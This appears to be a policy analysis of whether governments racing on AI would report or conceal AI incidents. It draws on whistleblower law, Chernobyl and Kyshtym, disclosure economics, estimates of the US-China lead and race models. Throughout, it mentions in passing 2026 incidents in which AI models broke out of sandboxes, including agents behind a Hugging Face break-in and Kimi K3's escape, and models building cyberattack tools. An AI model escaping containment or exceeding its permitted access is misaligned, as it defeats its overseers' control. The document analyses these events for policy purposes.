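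Officials in a race probably fear discovery by foreign intelligence more than any other kind, but it may not lead to public exposure. A rival that discovers an incident can publish it, save it for a useful moment, or quietly check its own systems. Only publication would bring the domestic pressure that the government was trying to avoid.

### Can staff speak safely?

American law protects some AI whistleblowers better than others. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a model escaping its sandbox may not fit any of them. If an OpenAI employee had warned a government body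 about the risk before the Hugging Face break-in, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

State laws fill some of the gap. New York protects more than reports of illegal conduct, and in September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Most of the 2026 breakouts would have fallen far below that threshold. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

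Congress is considering a stronger bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, a violation of federal law, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology. They could report to Congress, the attorney general, a regulator or a supervisor with power to act. The Senate and House versions are both still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote.

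Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The bill would not cover researchers at independent groups that test a developer's models. A whistleblower reporting a danger might also have to prove that the employer had failed to respond appropriately, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also does not protect anyone who goes public, even after official channels have failed.

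That last gap matters most if the government itself is hiding the incident. A report to a regulator helps officials learn what a company has done, but they may keep it secret. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues more broadly that American law punishes workers who report to the wrong audience. A member of Congress or a journalist could still make the incident public, but an official who gives a journalist classified information has no legal protection and may go to prison.

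The rules proposed for the Pentagon have the same limit. In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted a program through which service members, civilian staff and contractors could report AI incidents, including systems operating outside their approved limits. The draft includes procedures for classified information, but the reports would go to an official inside the department, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The program might stop a laboratory from hiding a breakout from the defense secretary, but it would do little to make the secretary disclose it outside the department.

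The European Union has gone further on paper. Its AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* said it would. But an accident in a national security program may not breach the act, which exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

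Some people speak up without protection. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. But a state program can vet its staff, limit what each person knows and prosecute those who talk, so a government's secrets would probably leak more slowly than a company's.

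### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not tell the world. Within two days, instruments at Sweden's Forsmark power plant, more than 1,000 kilometers away, detected radiation on workers. Forsmark's staff looked for a leak in their own plant before they realized that the contamination had come from the air. The Soviet government admitted the accident on the evening of April 28.

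The silence harmed Soviet citizens. The authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat on the afternoon of April 27 but were slow to warn people farther away. Children kept drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. A prompt warning about milk would have prevented many of those cases.

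Secrecy about an earlier accident had helped cause the one at Chernobyl. In November 1975, a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that revealed weaknesses in the design. Soviet officials did not properly share the lessons with the operators of other plants. The secrecy lasted more than ten years, and during that time it would have looked like a success. If officials had shared the lessons, the crew at Chernobyl might have understood how unstable their reactor could become at low power.

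But the Soviet nuclear program continued for some time after the Chernobyl accident was exposed. Operators restarted two of the plant's three surviving reactors before the end of 1986. Public opposition stopped work on many planned reactors only later, as Soviet politics opened up. A closed state could withstand even this disaster for a while, which suggests that hiding the accident at first had not protected much.

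### Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and nobody had repaired it. The wind carried a radioactive plume some 300 kilometers northeast, over an area where about 270,000 people lived. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map, because Soviet maps did not show the plant's city.

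Most of the fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, unlike the fallout from Chernobyl. A week after the explosion, the authorities began evacuating villages without telling people why. They eventually moved more than 10,000 people, some of them after almost two years. Vague reports reached the Western press in April 1958, and a Viennese newspaper published some details in March 1959. The wider world did not understand what had happened until 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in *New Scientist*. The Soviet government began to release its records in 1989.

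This is the best case for concealment. The secret largely held for 19 years, the plant kept making plutonium for Soviet weapons, and the government faced no public demand to stop. In a race measured in months, a secret would need to last only a small fraction of that time.

The Soviet Union's main rival did find out, though. The CIA had known of the accident since 1959 but kept quiet. Anna Gyorgy, who obtained the agency's files through a freedom of information request, thought it was protecting the young American nuclear industry. If she was right, the CIA feared that news of a Soviet accident would make Americans doubt their own reactors. Her explanation fits the way people in the Western nuclear industry mocked Medvedev's account in 1976. But Gyorgy campaigned against nuclear power, so she had a reason to attribute the CIA's silence to the industry's influence.

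The CIA might also have wanted to protect its sources. American U-2 planes were secretly photographing the Soviet Union in those years, and in May 1960 Soviet missiles shot one down over the Urals. Publishing what the agency knew about Mayak could have helped Moscow work out how it knew. The agency may also have been unsure of the facts. As late as 1982, Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published a study of claims that a weapons test had caused the contamination. All three explanations could be true, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered.

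A government protecting its sources may stay silent about almost any foreign AI incident, while one protecting an industry will keep quiet only if the news would frighten its own public. An American agency that learned of a Chinese breakout in 2026 might worry that disclosing it would strengthen calls for a slowdown at home, but it might also welcome the chance to embarrass Beijing. Intelligence agencies are also no longer the only ones able to find such incidents, since a private American firm publicly reported the escape of China's Kimi K3.

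Kyshtym is weaker evidence that hiding an accident preserves a state's position. A government that could move thousands of people from their homes without explaining why could probably have announced the accident and kept the plant running. Secrecy spared the government embarrassment and awkward questions, but there is little sign that it prevented a pause in the plant's work. It also harmed the villagers who stayed on contaminated land.

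### What outsiders read into silence

Even if nobody leaks a secret, people may draw conclusions from the silence. In separate 1981 papers on what economists call unraveling, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually reveal it, because buyers assume that a silent seller has something bad to hide.

Suppose a government inspects its AI program every year. Everyone knows the inspection happens, and the government can publish or withhold the result but cannot fake it. The result is a score for the year's worst incident, either 0 (no incident), 2 (minor), 6 (serious) or 10 (grave), and each score is equally likely.

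If the government never published, outsiders would assume the average, 4.5. A government with a clean result wants people to know it, so it publishes. Silence now means a 2, a 6 or a 10, which average 6, so a government with a minor incident publishes too. The average for those still silent is then 8, so a government with a serious incident does better by admitting to a 6. Only a government with a grave incident stays silent, and outsiders correctly take silence to mean a 10.

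Ronald Dye found an exception in 1985, when he showed that silence can be safe if outsiders cannot tell whether someone has any news. Suppose officials have a 50 percent chance of learning what happened in their program and cannot prove that they know nothing. Out of 1,000 such governments, 500 know nothing, and their programs still average 4.5. Another 125 know of a serious incident and 125 of a grave one. If those 250 keep quiet, the average for the 750 silent governments is (500 × 4.5 + 125 × 6 + 125 × 10) / 750, or about 5.7.

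A government with a minor incident still publishes, because the incident's severity is 2 and outsiders would assume 5.7 if it stayed silent. A government with a serious or grave incident gains by staying silent, because outsiders may think it doesn't know what happened. Better monitoring makes hiding an incident harder. If officials had a 90 percent chance of knowing about an incident, only governments with a grave one would hide it, and outsiders would take silence to mean a severity of about 8.3.

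Dye's exception applies to most governments with AI incidents today, especially incidents confined to a laboratory. Developers took weeks or months to notice several of the breakouts of 2026, so a government that says nothing may be unaware of an incident. Its silence is also unlikely to stand out, because there is little routine reporting of incidents. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

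Silence from China is even harder to interpret. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products. The group campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it has an interest in finding that contrast. If the finding is right, outsiders learn almost nothing from a Chinese laboratory's silence about incidents. Chinese developers may still be reporting incidents to their own government, whose rules require them to report some kinds of unlawful content.

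Unraveling can also fail when a government expects a damaging pause, because it assumes that publishing itself does the government no harm. In the inspection example, suppose publishing were as bad for the government as three extra points of severity. A government with a serious incident would then count an admission as a 9 and prefer the 8 it gets from silence. The more officials fear a pause, the more they will hide, even when everyone knows that they have news.

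The exception may not last. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Once they have auditors, developers will find it harder to tell the US government they didn't know about an incident. A foreign government will still have to guess what the US government knows, unless the auditors publish their findings or the two governments regularly exchange reports.

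### Do people punish exposure more than admission?

Some evidence suggests that people are more lenient toward those who disclose their own bad news, but most of it concerns individuals and companies. In mock-trial experiments published in 1993, the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that jurors were more lenient when a side revealed damaging information about itself than when its opponent revealed it. But a legislature has to decide what to do about a dangerous technology, not just judge one person as a juror does, so it may find a government honest and still vote for a pause.

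Uber's handling of a data breach shows how severe the legal penalty for hiding an incident can be. Hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them $100,000 and hid the theft for a year. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay American states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Much of that punishment was for the cover-up. A state could prosecute its own officials for a similar cover-up, but a rival state cannot prosecute them.

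Chernobyl allows a rough comparison of silence and disclosure within one case. The Soviet silence in April 1986 infuriated foreign governments. That August, a Soviet delegation in Vienna gave foreign experts a long, detailed account of the accident. The experts received it warmly, although it blamed the operators and left out much of what Soviet engineers knew about the reactor's flaws. Candor was only one reason for the better mood, since four months had passed and the immediate danger was over.

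Complaints about AI incidents in 2026 were often about how people had learned of them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He argued that the AI Office should therefore use its powers more actively. OpenAI had published within about a day of realizing that its agents were responsible, so even prompt disclosure can anger an official who thinks he should have been told first.

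All these comparisons are between an admission and a secret that came out. They leave out secrets that stayed hidden, which is what a government hopes for when it conceals an incident. For a state in a race, the worst consequence of exposure might be that its rival stops believing it. A government caught hiding one breakout would struggle to convince its rival that its next warning was complete or that its next offer to slow down was sincere.

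## How does the size of the lead change the decision to report?

A state two years ahead could admit an incident, stop work for three months and keep most of its lead, while a state ten weeks ahead might restart in second place. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ran from about three months to about eight, so a US decision to report could depend on which estimate the government accepted.

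### How far ahead is the United States?

The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them, while the best American models are closed and customers can use them only through the developer. Researchers who want to know how far China trails therefore often measure how far open models trail closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the simplest method, which was to find the day a closed model on public sale first matched the score of the best open model. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months.

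Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does much the same with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two earlier Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

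The US government's estimate is larger. In May, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing, which assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. It found the capabilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the dates on which American and Chinese models had reached each level. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which on CAISI's scale means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

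| Estimate by | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Date (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, on average | General ability | May | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some with private tests | May | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | July | 4 to 7 months |
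| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the difference between estimates of the lead comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and DeepSeek V4 74 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 78 and 44 percent. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, so private tests are probably the better guide to the size of the lead.

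The size of the lead also depends on which ability is measured. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But CAISI rated it below Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Officials worried about a rival's hacking would use a different figure for the lead than officials worried about its share of the software market.

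All these estimates measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach the present American level. These two times are equal only if both countries advance at the same pace. In Raschka's data, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, was 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers would need about three months to close that gap if they gained 10 points a month, and about six months if they gained 5.

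Evidence on China's pace is mixed. Chinese developers have much less hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the length of the tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Followers often move faster because they know what is possible, so they may slow down as they draw level.

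Unreleased models make the true lead even harder to know. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. Comparing only models on public sale leaves both out and so understates the American lead. Chinese developers may also be holding back stronger models, which would make the true lead smaller.

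Governments may have better information about the size of the lead. A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee has a classified annex. The public part describes the performance of Chinese open models as "near-frontier" but doesn't give the gap in months.

### Did the gap move in the second half of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training between July and October, so a rival that used the time well should have gained ground. At first sight, China did. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, according to Raschka, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. The gap shrank by about a month, roughly the length of the American halts.

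By December 3, though, the gap was back to 93 days. Such an estimate grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops. Just before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Kimi K3 must have been more than six months behind, although another Chinese model may have overtaken it by then. The measured gap can therefore change by months between releases while the race itself hardly changes. Mozilla also describes a gap that resets with each release cycle.

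The cybersecurity results don't show a clear trend either. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model that could. American models had improved further by then. UK AISI's July estimate and Barry's October estimate overlap, and they come from different tests on different models.

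Press reports from September to November 2026 differed on whether China was catching up or falling behind. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in scores at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that gap into months, however, requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

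A fixed set of tests would not reliably measure a lead over time, because old tests become too easy to separate the best models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides its comparison of models into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

The halts of 2026 had no clear effect on the lead. They may have been too short, or the releases may not show how fast each side was moving. An American halt may also slow China. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Republican chairmen behind that finding want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to play down what Chinese engineers achieved on their own. If they are even partly right, a pause in American releases would give Chinese developers less to copy. A pause in training that left existing models on sale would not have this effect for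 some time.

### The missile gap

Governments have misjudged a lead before and acted on the mistake. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

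The missile gap was in America's favor. American spy satellites began to return film in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Even that was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles and the United States had 40. The Americans kept building missiles anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

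The people who made the wrong estimate had secret intelligence, so a classified annex can also be wrong. The Air Force also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, because it operated the missiles that would counter it. The Army and Navy thought the Soviet force was much smaller. An AI company that wants fewer rules, or an agency that wants a larger budget, has a similar reason to describe the lead as small.

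American officials had made the opposite mistake about satellites. They underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik launched in October 1957, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program little priority. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

Khrushchev's bluff would be harder to repeat with a released AI model, because foreign engineers can test it within hours. But a government could still exaggerate the abilities of its laboratories' unreleased models. Rival officials who believed the claim might hide an incident that their country could have reported with little risk to its position.

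### A worked example

Suppose a government learns of an incident and expects its rival to continue at full speed whatever happens. If it reports the incident, there is a 30 percent chance of a three-month pause. If it hides the incident, there is a 50 percent chance of exposure. Exposure would bring a 50 percent chance of a pause, which would last six months rather than three because of the cover-up. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

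A state that reports an incident loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months of its lead on average, while a state that hides one loses 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 months. If the chance of exposure is q instead of 50 percent, the average loss from hiding is 3q months, which is less than 0.9 only when q is below 30 percent. A government that values every month of its lead equally should therefore report unless it is fairly confident that it can keep the incident secret.

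Some governments may care only about keeping some lead, however small, because their officials believe that whoever is ahead at the decisive moment takes everything. For them, a pause as long as the lead or longer would mean losing the race.

| Lead | Chance of losing all of it by reporting | Chance of losing all of it by hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 25% |
| 6 months | 0% | 25% |
| 8 months | 0% | 0% |

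With a six-month lead, reporting is clearly safer because it can lead to a pause of three months at most. With a three-month lead, even that pause would lose the race, so the government chooses whichever option is less likely to cause any pause. Hiding then becomes safer as long as the chance of exposure is below 60 percent, twice the earlier threshold. With an eight-month lead, neither choice can lose the race, so the government can again compare average pause lengths, which favor reporting.

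Officials rarely know exactly how large their lead is. Suppose they think it is either three months or six, and r is the probability they give to three. They would then lose the race with probability 0.3r if they reported the incident, and with probability 0.25 if they hid it, whichever lead they had. Hiding is safer only if r is more than 0.25/0.3, or about 83 percent. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 would not justify being nearly that confident that it was only three months. A government that faced these odds and was unsure of its lead should report, even if it cared only about keeping that lead.

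The thin-lead case also depends on tiny differences. A three-month pause lasts about 91 days. By Raschka's measure, the American lead on December 3 would have outlasted such a pause by two days, but the lead on November 4 would not have.

A shorter pause changes the result much more. If reporting could bring only a three-week pause, about as long as OpenAI's two halts combined, a government with a three-month lead could not lose that lead by reporting, and the argument for hiding the incident would no longer hold. That argument requires a pause at least as long as the lead, and no AI incident had produced one by early December.

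The example leaves out time. Reporting an incident causes a pause now, whereas exposure may come a year later, when the lead could be longer or shorter. Officials who expect their lead to grow have a reason to delay reporting, while those who expect the rival to catch up have a reason to report now. Treating a one-day lead as victory and a tie as defeat is also rather extreme. Most governments probably fall somewhere between the two ways of counting, so a small lead would make hiding an incident more tempting but not the obvious choice.

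### How a lead affects safety

The example assumes an incident has happened, but the size of the lead also affects how carefully a state works beforehand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this effect with an early and widely discussed model of an AI race.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams.

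Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the trailing team must cut its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, or equivalently, s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken, and can be completely safe once its lead is as large as the enmity.

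Between bitter enemies (enmity e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.6 cuts that chance to 40 percent. Halving the enmity also helps, because a lead of 0.2 then allows a safety level of 0.4. A state with a thin lead feels that it can't stop to repair its test environments, as a state with a comfortable lead can, so it will probably have more incidents to hide.

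Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In one case, two teams are bitter enemies whose capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, a 33 percent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 percent chance if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is just behind cuts corners to stay in front. With half the enmity and half the range of capabilities, disaster is more likely when each team knows only its own capabilities (56 percent) than when each knows both (42 percent).

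The size of the lead matters because an incident report also reveals something about the reporting state's AI capabilities. If a hostile rival learns from a report that the race is closer than it thought, both sides may become more reckless.

The model is too simple for this conclusion to generalize far. Once both teams have chosen their safety levels, the more capable team is certain to win, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams choose only once, so neither can pause, repair a fault or warn anyone. Armstrong and colleagues list uncertain knowledge, differing levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time as possible refinements.

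### What if progress is uncertain?

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model. Two states again choose between safety and speed, but the one that performs better is now more likely to win, not certain to. The probability that a state with performance k beats a rival with performance j is e^(mk)/(e^(mk) + e^(mj)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 percent when m is 10.

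Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The United States greatly increased its spending and tested the first bomb in 1945, although some physicists still worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

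In this model, openness leads both states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In one simulation with high enmity (0.9), publicly known capabilities were safer than private ones when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above that.

History gives some support to both halves of the theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states able to build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, stay out of the race because everyone can see how far behind they are. Sputnik, a public success in a close contest, made the United States hurry. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because it kept them secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate the theory, and South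 Africa was hiding weapons rather than an accident.

If AI progress was as predictable in late 2026 as the steady rise in test scores suggests, the race was fairly decisive, so a report that revealed a narrow gap would add to the danger. But rivals could already see the gap between released models, and the important secret was how good the unreleased ones were. A report showing that American laboratories were well ahead of their public products might persuade China that it was further behind than it thought. In the model, that makes both sides more careful.

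Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own investment. This version seems closer to an AI race than the original, because the breakouts of 2026 happened during testing, so a trailing laboratory can do harm without coming first.

The theory does not yet cover the decision to report. States in the model cannot choose what to reveal, because their information is fixed from the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later work. The states in the model also know how decisive the race is, while real officials can only guess. Finally, the model leaves out the fact that a report can warn of a shared danger.

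A larger lead may not always make a state more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader may race if it is certain to win, but uncertainty about the technology can take away that confidence. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader can choose any level of precaution, so it uses its advantage to be safer. Real governments can also choose a middle course, as the companies did in 2026 when they stopped only some of their work. The more finely a government can adjust its precautions, the more likely it is to use a large lead to be somewhat more careful.

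### The state that is behind

A trailing state can also fear a pause. Suppose China is three months behind and believes that falling more than six months behind would put it out of the race. With the same assumed odds as before, reporting would leave it at most six months behind and still in contention, while hiding would carry a 25 percent chance of leaving it nine months behind. If it started five months behind, even the three-month pause would put it out of the race. Hiding would then be slightly safer, with a 25 percent chance of losing the race against 30 percent for reporting. Leader and follower alike are most tempted to hide when they are close to the point at which they think the race is lost.

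Lim and Kok reported that Beijing has objected to measures that might restrict its ability to catch up. A Chinese official could see a pause after an incident as another such restriction, even if China imposed it on itself.

Secrecy may be harder for the trailing state once its models are public. An American firm, for example, discovered Kimi K3's escape. In the worked example, if the chance of exposure were 80 percent instead of 50, the state would lose 2.4 months on average by hiding the incident, against 0.9 by reporting it. The higher chance of exposure does not apply to models still inside a Chinese laboratory, where the government has better control of the news.

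The trailing state's behavior also limits how safe the leader can be. The most decisive version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model has known capabilities, enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45. In it, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.05. The follower still loses, but the threat of being overtaken keeps the leader from being more careful. The human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* behaved similarly, though Stafford and colleagues would expect this only from a hostile rival close behind.

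A trailing state probably has more incidents to report, but it may be less willing to report them if it thinks one more delay would put it out of the race. It might also have a reason to exaggerate. A story about a model breaking out of its laboratory is embarrassing, but it also suggests that the model is powerful, which could be useful to a government that wants to look closer to the lead than it is. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles to win concessions, but his boasts led the United States to build a thousand missiles of its own.

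Each side may also believe that its own position is in danger. Americans who read that the gap is 64 days and Chinese officials who read that the same gap is eight months could both conclude that pausing is too risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly disclosing how many missiles it had. Moscow would have had to admit that it was far behind, and Beijing would have to do the same to reassure Washington this way.

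## Can a government report an incident without accepting a pause?

The United States and China have, in effect, agreed that a government can report an incident without accepting a pause. When they set up the incident channel in September 2026, neither promised to stop training, using or releasing any model after an alert. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the surrounding talks carried no commitment to slow AI development. But in early December the channel was still little more than a sentence in each government's account of a summit. The agreement shows what both governments will accept on paper, but nobody has yet seen what happens when one of them reports an incident.

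### The incident channel, from May to December

The American and Chinese governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. It says Washington mainly wanted to manage risk, while Beijing mainly wanted to steady the wider relationship. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

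On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a way of communicating rather than a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls, the issue Beijing had pressed hardest to reopen, out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

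Expectations for the summit were low. On September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By September 26, both governments had announced the channel.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching statements from the White House and China's State Council. The White House wrote that the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the State Council wrote "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange of views by November, and China promised it in November. Neither quoted sentence obliges a country to report anything, so a government could open the channel and never use it without breaking its word.

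Each side then said what it did not want the talks to become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

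Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

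Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

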